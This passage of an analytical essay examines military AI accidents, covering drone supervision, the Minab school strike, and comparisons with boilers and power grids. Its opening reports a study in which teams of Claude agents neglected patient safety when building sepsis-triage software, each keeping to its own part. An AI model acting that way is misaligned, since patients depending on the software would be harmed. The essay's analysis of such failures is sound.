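Machines on the same side can also interact badly, even without time pressure. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single AI agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one job, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss.

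With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams of agents than for software built by a single agent. With the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, found the danger to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found it. Those three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent kept to its own part and none looked after the whole program.

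The result was weaker on a second task, building a news recommender. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A team's good behaviour on one task is therefore poor evidence that it will behave well on another.

Neither group chats nor peer review among the agents reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety was not enough. On aircraft carriers, by contrast, every sailor's duty to halt flight operations seems to work, perhaps because the sailors have years of training and can see the whole deck.

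All the models were versions of Claude, and none of the tasks was military. Still, a force that puts an AI checker at each stage of targeting shouldn't assume anything is checking the final result.

### What a supervisor can stop

In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a camera-guided weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre uses the case to show how a person can act as a fail-safe, halting an attack when circumstances differ from what the planners expected.

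Preventing the first mistake, as that crew did, requires enough time to check the target before the weapon strikes. A supervisor who misses the first mistake can prevent the second only if r × T is smaller than M in the formula above, meaning the weapon still has shots left when the supervisor steps in. If neither condition holds, supervision is nominal because the supervisor can prevent neither mistake.

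The delay T includes the time people need to understand the problem. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard the bang when an oxygen tank exploded, yet they and ground control took 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings. A supervisor monitoring a remote weapon on a screen has less information than they had.

Small drones leave an operator very little time to check a target. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes AI software for drones, gives a flying speed of roughly 20 metres a second. At that speed, a drone that first recognises a vehicle at 200 metres reaches it in about ten seconds. Auterion (2026), another drone-software company, announced that one operator had commanded three strike drones at once in a live-fire test in Florida. If three drones flying at 20 metres a second recognised targets 200 metres away at the same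 moment, and each check took eight seconds, the operator could finish only one check before the drones reached their targets. The other two drones would have to attack unchecked or circle and wait, which would give the enemy time to shoot them down.

Scharre's preferred solution is to combine people and machines, as in chess played by a human with a computer's help. He conceded in 2016 that in games with only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, the human added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected the same to become true of games with more time for each move as computers improved.

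Missile defence often moves too fast for a person to approve each shot. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a mode that fires unless a person intervenes. This is reasonable on a crewed ship facing a salvo of missiles, because the weapon attacks objects rather than people and the crew can physically disable it. A remote supervisor cannot physically disable the weapon, and the fault that makes it misbehave may also cut the communications link.

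When there is slightly more time, a force can leave the precise tracking to software and give a person a specific check to make. In C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, the software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

### The sceptical case

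In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, Lewis (2018) argues that a weapon never acts alone, although much of this discussion treats it as though it did. Commanders set rules of engagement, planners choose areas and targets, lawyers review weapons, and testers certify them for particular conditions. He concludes that common fears about military AI either assume technology that does not exist or ignore this wider process, and that the real risk from what people fear is low.

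His best evidence comes from Afghanistan. Under General Stanley McChrystal, the international force there made protecting civilians a priority, studied normal life in an area before attacking, and placed snipers in advance so that troops needed air strikes less often. With these changes, the force made more of its decisions before combat, and it caused fewer civilian casualties. In Perrow's terms, planners added slack. The same approach could work for an autonomous weapon if people do the difficult thinking before launch.

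Lewis warns against using "black box" systems to choose targets without independent verification, and he lists the lack of a human override as a risk. He also points out that military units often misunderstand each other and usually resolve it by talking. A weapon operating in radio silence can't be corrected this way, so an ordinary misunderstanding can end in an attack.

Later events have weakened his reassuring conclusion more than his method. He expected armed forces to use only narrow AI, built for one task, but a few years later Maven's users were asking a language model open-ended questions. He also saw slow procurement as a protection, since it took an average of 91 months to get from first analysis to first use. The Pentagon now wants new models in service within 30 days of release, and it has cut its testing staff.

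The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a harder case for Lewis. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), it carried a minicomputer of a kind that hobbyists buy for a few hundred dollars. A force can launch such a weapon without most of the institutions Lewis describes. The attack did involve a human process, but if Ukrainian officials are right, people used it to aim the drone at a petrol station. Lewis is right that the wider process determines much of the risk, but it lowers the risk only when the people running it want it to and have the time and staff to do so.

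### Limits that put slack back

The simplest way to reduce damage potential is to limit where, when and at what a weapon may fire. Suppose an area has two lorries per square kilometre and a drone's software mistakes 2 percent of lorries for tanks. Within five kilometres of a point there are about 157 lorries, and the software will mislabel about three. Within one kilometre, an area 25 times smaller, there are about six, and the software will probably mislabel none, even though its error rate is the same.

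A Swedish test used this kind of limit. The drone "relied on a human-drawn map", according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). That report appeared in September 2026, but *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026) dates the flight to January. People set the limits and started the mission. The drone then found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A pilot stood by with a constant link to the drone and did not intervene.

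Scaleout, whose software the drone used, published its own account of a strike demonstration in February. That account names a different drone and different targets, so it may describe another flight. In that system, a drone that loses sight of its target flies to the last place it saw it and looks again. This is useful when a vehicle drives behind a building, but it could also lead the drone to a similar vehicle that has since arrived. A boundary on a map would not prevent that if both vehicles were inside it. A boundary also fails if jamming makes the drone miscalculate its position.

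Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. Scharre calls the weapon "fail-safe" if it then attacks only targets that people have already approved, "fail-dangerous" if it may also use limited force to defend itself, and "fail-deadly" if it may attack new targets. The Danish company Nordic Wing described a stricter limit than "fail-safe" to Nordic Defence Sector, saying that its Raptor drones destroy themselves in the air if they cannot acquire a target or lose their radio link for a long time. The drawback is that an enemy can defeat the drone by jamming it for long enough.

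American policy includes limits of this sort. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 to reduce unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that operators did not intend to attack. The revised version of January 2023 requires testing to confirm that an autonomous weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise stops or requests further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases under human supervision are exempt from that review.

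The directive is policy and not a statute, so the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive its requirements.

Rivals could in principle agree to add some of the slack that neither will risk adding alone. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even a written agreement would need to specify when the human acts, because a person who launches a Harpy and a person who has ten seconds to check three drones are both involved in the decision.

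## The Minab school strike of 2026 as a test case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets that day, and many people blamed AI. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 26 November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

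### The strike

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of the morning of the strike. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a walled compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images that the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and no watchtowers.

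Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. The strike came at about 10.45, while some children were still waiting, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It hit at least five buildings in the compound.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian casualties, made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165. Iranian state media reported 168, and Iranian officials later said at least 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180, and a CNN report summarised by Libnanews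 (2026) gives nearly 200. Reuters (2026) quotes an Iranian ambassador's figure of 150, which covers only students.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The US government has not formally admitted responsibility, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

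### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used the agency's outdated data to set the coordinates. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the building was now a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report for this account. According to that report, staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

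The dates weaken the case for blaming old imagery. The Decoder reports that the pictures used were seven years old, which would mean they were taken in about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If both dates are right, reviewers could have seen that the building was separate from the base, as the analyst apparently did.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual checks on a target of this type. Planners choose it well before a war, and reviewers look at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Nobody has said whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The procedure is weak because the software looks for a change only after a person suspects one.

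It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and approved the school strike and others.

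The Pentagon had also dismissed many of the people who might have caught the mistake. Its civilian harm teams helped confirm that targets were military and draw up no-strike lists of protected sites, according to an NPR report on WYSU's website (2026). The Intercept (2026) reports that the main centre for this work shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

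Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said that the list was already known to be out of date. The cuts may explain why nobody found the error in time, but they cannot explain the wrong database entry or the stranded note, which are both older than the cuts.

### The dispute over AI's role

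Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) says that officials familiar with the inquiry also told Bloomberg of heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines, along with the outdated intelligence.

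"Recommended" could mean that Maven picked out the site itself, or that it moved an existing database entry to an on-screen list, which a program without machine learning could do.

Others attribute the failure to data and procedure. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March said that investigators had looked at AI and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Crootof suspects that bad data went into a target-selection system, but mainly blames the Pentagon for choosing targets in a flawed way and scrapping its own safeguards. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook the school for a base is too narrow, because AI can amplify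 existing failures.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The wrong label came from people, but Maven could still have made it more dangerous by passing it along faster and giving reviewers a reason to trust it. The officials who spoke in March were explaining where the error came from, while Bloomberg's sources were also explaining why it wasn't caught.

Albergotti reports a third view, that more AI would have prevented the strike. An internet search could have revealed the school, and a scan of Iranian business listings found it. This is a good argument for an automatic check, but not for the AI that was in use, because Maven was already combining data from many sources and there is no report that it raised an alarm.

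Central Command has since adopted this remedy. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, again relying on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official database. The military has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

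Such a check could save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose 5 of 1,000 listed sites are wrongly classified, and the software flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Reviewers could then study about 54 flagged sites closely instead of all 1,000, and four or five of the flags would be real errors. But the software needs evidence that did not come from the database. If it compared the Minab entry only with reports copied from that entry, it would find no discrepancy. Automation bias is also a risk, because reviewers may treat the other 946 sites as cleared.

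Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2018 CNA paper, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. The Pentagon has also weakened that check. The Intercept reports that the department scrapped a database of civilian harm and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

### Was it foreseeable?

A normal accident has to be unforeseen, but the general danger at Minab was well known. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, but the building was the Chinese embassy. The air strike killed three people. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the staff was spread thin.

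At Minab, someone had identified the particular building. This was a more specific warning than the Davis-Besse memo gave before Three Mile Island, because the memo described a type of accident but did not name the plant. The path to the accident also looks simple. One office passed a wrong label to another office, which turned it into coordinates. On the present evidence, this was a component failure accident rather than a normal accident.

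Perrow's point about hindsight is a fair reason not to blame whoever missed the 2019 note, but it does not show that the hazard was unforeseen. His doubts about redundancy fit the case better. Several offices were supposed to check the target, and each could assume another had done so. If they all started from the same database entry, their checks were also far from independent.

Ding's theory explains the old database well, because its users had a known problem and the replacement was late. It does not explain a commander who ignores a warning or a secretary of defense who dismisses the people who check targets. High reliability theory addresses those choices, which are about priorities in the force that runs the operation.

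### Opacity and speed

Nothing reported so far shows that the opacity of a model played a part. Anyone with access could read the incorrect label, and officials could describe its origin within two weeks. Opacity may have mattered later, if Maven ranked the site for reasons that users could not see or a language model left something out when summarising documents. According to The New York Times, Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. No public account shows what either system produced for this site.

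Speed is harder to judge. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo of the first day was over twice that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. The New York Times notes that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

But if Albergotti's sources are right, the compound had been on a target list long before the war, and the United States and Israel chose when to attack. Ten minutes is enough to look at a recent picture of a site and run a quick search. Doing that for each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets would take about 167 hours, which fourteen people could cover in one 12-hour shift. Planners therefore seem to have had enough slack to check the targets but not used it. The number of targets may have mattered more than the speed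 of the strikes, because a longer list leaves less time for each site unless the staff grows, and the civilian harm staff had shrunk.

### What the inquiry would have to show

Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021 and give details.

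| If the inquiry finds that | The strike was largely |
|---|---|
| Commanders saw that the intelligence was out of date and went ahead | A known risk that the force accepted |
| Nobody who approved the target could have seen the 2019 note, because the repair of the database was years late | A procurement failure of the kind Ding describes |
| Joining systems in Maven led offices to drop checks in a way nobody had foreseen | A normal accident |
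| Reviewers approved the site because Maven had recommended it | A case of automation bias |
| A model examined recent pictures and labelled the school as military | A learned system's own error |

More than one of these may be true. To tell them apart, investigators would need Maven's stored output for the site, the versions of the models in use, and a log of who opened the entry and for how long. The log would help show how much speed mattered. If reviewers made the same mistake in peacetime, with plenty of time to examine the site, the pace of the first day cannot have been the main cause.

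The inquiry would also have to examine targets that did not lead to a mistaken strike. If hundreds of entries had an unread note or an old picture and reviewers caught nearly all of these problems, Minab was a rare failure of a process that mostly worked. If they caught almost none, other strikes among the campaign's 13,000 probably relied on information just as old.

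## Comparison with engines and electrical systems

Accident inquiries did much to make engines and power grids safe enough to rely on. A similar inquiry, into Minab, is still unpublished. Several writers compare military AI with engines and power grids, but mostly not to argue that armed forces will get used to AI's failures as they got used to engine trouble.

### What the analogy claims

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that AI is much more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon, because it has so many uses. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2019) adds that military use of AI is no more worrying in itself than military use of computers or electricity, but makes exceptions for some applications, such as autonomous weapons.

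*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the fullest version of this comparison. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, spreads into many uses, and brings its full benefits only when other things change to suit it. Factories that swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. Armed forces were also slow to adapt. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only half its battle fleet had centrally directed firing. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

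These claims are about how widely a technology spreads, how fast, and which countries gain from it. They could all be true of AI even if AI failed in ways that no engine ever has. The analogy's defenders don't deny this. Ding and Dafoe write that AI and electricity differ in many other respects, including autonomy, and Scharre describes AI's brittleness, opacity and exposure to enemy manipulation. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, warns that people who treat AI adoption as a race tend to overlook the accident risks.

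The history of engines shows that armed forces tolerate many accidents. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre reports that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020. Accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the forces. A military that accepts this might reasonably accept a learned system about as dangerous as a helicopter, provided it can find out how dangerous the system is.

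### Exploding boilers

Engineers can calculate how close a steam boiler is to bursting. Steam at pressure p, in a cylinder of radius r with a wall of thickness t, stretches the wall with a stress of

σ = p × r / t.

A boiler one metre across, with a wall 10 millimetres thick and steam at about ten times atmospheric pressure (1 megapascal), has a wall stress of 1 × 500 / 10 = 50 megapascals. If the iron breaks at 300 megapascals, the boiler has a safety margin of six. If rust removes half the wall, the stress doubles and the margin falls to three. An inspector can measure the wall and calculate the remaining margin.

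Early boiler makers could not do this reliably, because they didn't know how strong hot iron was or how much pressure a boiler held. By an official American estimate of 1848, about 230 steamboat explosions since 1816 had killed more than 2,500 people. Some engineers thought that water touching red-hot iron gave off hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, used federal money to test this and other explanations. It found no support for the hydrogen theory and measured the strength of iron at different temperatures. It also found that the taps crews used to check the water level could mislead them, as the pressurizer gauge misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

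Better knowledge alone did not stop the explosions. In 1838 Congress required boiler inspections on steamboats but set no proper standard for them. A stronger law in 1852 required pressure tests and licensed engineers, and explosions on passenger boats became less common. But in April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, mostly Union soldiers returning home from prison camps. A few days earlier, a mechanic had patched a leaking boiler instead of repairing it properly, and the boat was carrying several times its legal number of passengers.

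On land, insurers had a financial reason to prevent explosions. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) gives short accounts of explosions from the files of an English company that inspected and insured boilers. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote rules for building boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first national code in 1915. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, even as engineers raised steam pressures. Steel and manufacturing also improved in those years, so the codes were not the only cause.

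### The North American blackout of 2003

Grid operators expect equipment to fail. Under American guidelines, they were to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one line or generator, and to restore that ability within 30 minutes of a loss. Suppose four lines, each able to carry 100 units, share a load of 240, so each carries 60. If one fails, the other three carry 80 each. If a second fails before operators cut the load, the last two would have to carry 120 each, so they shut off too.

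The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) calculated that just before 3.05 that afternoon, the regional grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible equipment losses. But the operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, could no longer tell when a loss had happened, because their alarm software had failed at about 2.14 without alerting them. The regional coordinator's analysis software was also down for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst had fixed a problem and then gone to lunch without switching the software back to automatic.

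At 3.05 a FirstEnergy line touched an overgrown tree and shut off, although it was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Its power moved to other lines. A second line hit a tree at 3.32 and a third at 3.41. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the lost lines, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens, which showed no new alarms.

Just before 4.06 another line shut off without touching anything. Protective relays disconnect a line to save it from damage. They divide the voltage by the current, and a low result normally means a short circuit. On this line, the voltage was so low and the current so high that the relay, working as designed, responded as if there were a distant short circuit. Similar relays then disconnected line after line across several states and Ontario. By 4.13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected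 an area of about 50 million people.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the 2003 blackout was preventable, and its evidence is convincing. FirstEnergy had not cut back the trees or studied known weaknesses in its network, and its alarm software had failed before. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary, and Congress made them mandatory only in 2005. But the last few minutes fit Perrow's theory well, because devices meant to protect the grid spread the failure faster than anyone could respond.

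### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage, so some equipment has to absorb the excess. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, and Power Magazine's longer account, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

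| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.03 to 12.22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| From 12.32.00 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and absorb less reactive power. |
| 12.32.57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation. |
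| 12.33.16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts. |
| 12.33.17 | Plants in several provinces start to disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts. |
| 12.33.19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12.33.21 to 12.33.24 | The links to France disconnect and the Iberian grid collapses. |

Each plant that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more plants. Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts and others up to 440, so the safety margin was between zero and five kilovolts. Elsewhere in Europe, the usual upper limit was 420 kilovolts. Some plants disconnected even earlier than the rules allowed. Spain had equipment that could absorb more reactive power, but operators had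 to switch it on by hand and did not have time.

Automatic defences cut off customers as intended, but they could not stop the collapse because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, not excess voltage.

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote the panel's description of the cause as a "perfect storm of multiple factors". ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind, after more than a century of experience with grids. This is true of the full collapse, but Power Magazine reports that the root causes were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, so the industry had received a partial warning no more than about a year earlier.

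The panel also used simulations to test remedies. It found that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more heavy spinning machinery, which helps a grid resist sudden changes, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Investigators can also rerun an image-recognition system on an altered image, but they learn little from the result about how it will handle other images.

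### Seven points of comparison

| Question | Boilers and engines | Power grids | Learned recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can theory predict failure? | Largely, if engineers know the state of the metal | Largely, if the grid model is accurate | Not for a particular new image |
| Can engineers calculate a safety margin? | Yes, from stress and strength | Yes, for a list of possible losses | No, they can only measure error rates |
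| Do parts wear out gradually? | Yes | Some do, but a bad setting does not | No, but conditions can move away from the training data |
| Do units fail independently? | Mostly, apart from shared design faults | No, one loss puts strain on the rest | No, copies make the same errors |
| Is failure visible? | An explosion is, but a thin wall may not be | A blackout is, but its early stages may not be | Often not |
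| Can an enemy cause it? | Yes, with weapons or sabotage | Yes, with weapons or cyber attacks | Yes, sometimes just with netting or a cardboard box |
| Is repair local? | Usually | Often, but settings must suit the whole grid | Not when engineers retrain the model |

Browne and Bailey contrast AI with mechanical systems, which "typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways". This is a fair description of how a worn bearing fails, but older technology such as an electrical grid can also fail suddenly, invisibly and in many places at once.

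Joint failures have different causes in grids and learned systems, however, and need different remedies. When a line in a grid fails, its power shifts onto neighbouring lines, so operators can stop a cascade by cutting connections. Two drones with the same recogniser make the same mistakes even if they aren't connected, so disconnecting them doesn't help.

Armed forces have also long used electrical equipment that an enemy can disrupt. Ding and Dafoe cite an estimate that Allied electronic countermeasures made German anti-aircraft fire 70 to 75 percent less effective in the Second World War. Radar remained useful despite such countermeasures. But operators can often tell when their radar is being jammed, whereas an AI recognition system that misses a tank under netting may show nothing unusual.

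The contrast between opaque AI and engines or electrical systems is strongest in theory, safety margins and repair. If rust has halved the thickness of a boiler's wall, an engineer can calculate the new margin and replace the plate without weakening other boilers. Engineers cannot calculate such a margin for a recognition model, or be sure that retraining it won't cause new errors.

### Whether AI is simply young

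People who think AI is different can therefore point to the missing theory, the copied errors, an enemy who adapts, and models that keep changing. A defender of the analogy can answer that every young technology looks like this. In 1830 nobody could reliably explain why boilers exploded, and makers repeated one another's mistakes. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compares early steam engines with the software in dangerous machines. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, called deep neural networks "immature" in reliability, validation and several other respects, but these could improve as the technology develops.

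This is a good answer to anyone who says that learned systems can never become safe. It is less helpful to a commander who has to decide about one now, because making boilers safe took shared accident records and designs that stayed stable long enough to study, as well as time.

Boiler designs changed, but the stress formula applied to the new ones as well, so a lesson from one boiler could improve the next. Learned systems have no such theory, so they need stability even more than boilers did. Browne and Bailey warn that a model that was ready when a force deployed it can become "un-ready" later, for example after retraining. A force can keep a recogniser stable by leaving one version in service, but this is harder with language models because suppliers replace them so often.

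Military AI has less shared accident data than power grids do. The 49 members of the Iberian panel came from grid operators and regulators across Europe, and experts from two unaffected operators led it. Even so, according to Power Magazine, the panel asked for a permanent data-sharing system so that legal negotiations would not delay the next investigation. It also wanted operators to investigate every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation to learn from near-misses.

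Armed forces keep many of their failures secret and have good reason never to reveal them to rivals. A single force or alliance could still share failure records among its units. The US military grounded its Ospreys in 2023 because it treated one crash as a warning about the whole fleet. Someone would have to notice a recogniser's errors before a force could respond to them in the same way.

The speed at which AI spreads affects the risk from its failures, because people need time to learn to manage a new technology. In the United States, 36 years passed between the first deadly steamboat boiler explosions and the law of 1852, and another 63 passed before the national code. Armed forces adopted electricity over several decades, which gave them time to train people to maintain it. By May 1945 the British army's corps for maintaining electrical and mechanical equipment had 158,000 members.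 If AI spreads as slowly as Ding and Dafoe expect, armed forces may get some of the same benefit. But Maven went from its first algorithms to every Marine Corps command in nine years.

Years are also a rough measure of experience. Scharre reported in 2019 that the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day. Armed forces can run simulations too, but they have few records of real war to compare them with. Some will get more experience in long wars such as Ukraine's, but they will learn from it only if they find out what their weapons hit.

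Even with a mature theory of a hazard, a force can test for it too little. Engineers on the Osprey programme knew about vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift, and they planned 103 tests of it. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the programme ran only 33 because of schedule pressure, and in April 2000 the condition contributed to a crash that killed 19 service members. A force testing a learned system under the same pressure would also lack a theory for choosing which tests to plan.

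A recogniser could become safer over time, as boilers did, if a force leaves it unchanged and checks it regularly, at least where the enemy is slow to adapt. This is unlikely under present policy for a language model that suppliers keep replacing.

Engineers could limit the danger of steam before better boilers were available. James Watt used low-pressure steam and opposed high-pressure engines as unsafe. His engines were bulkier and less efficient than high-pressure ones, but they could do useful work with much less risk of an explosion. A military force can make a similar choice with a learned system by using it first where people have time to check its output.
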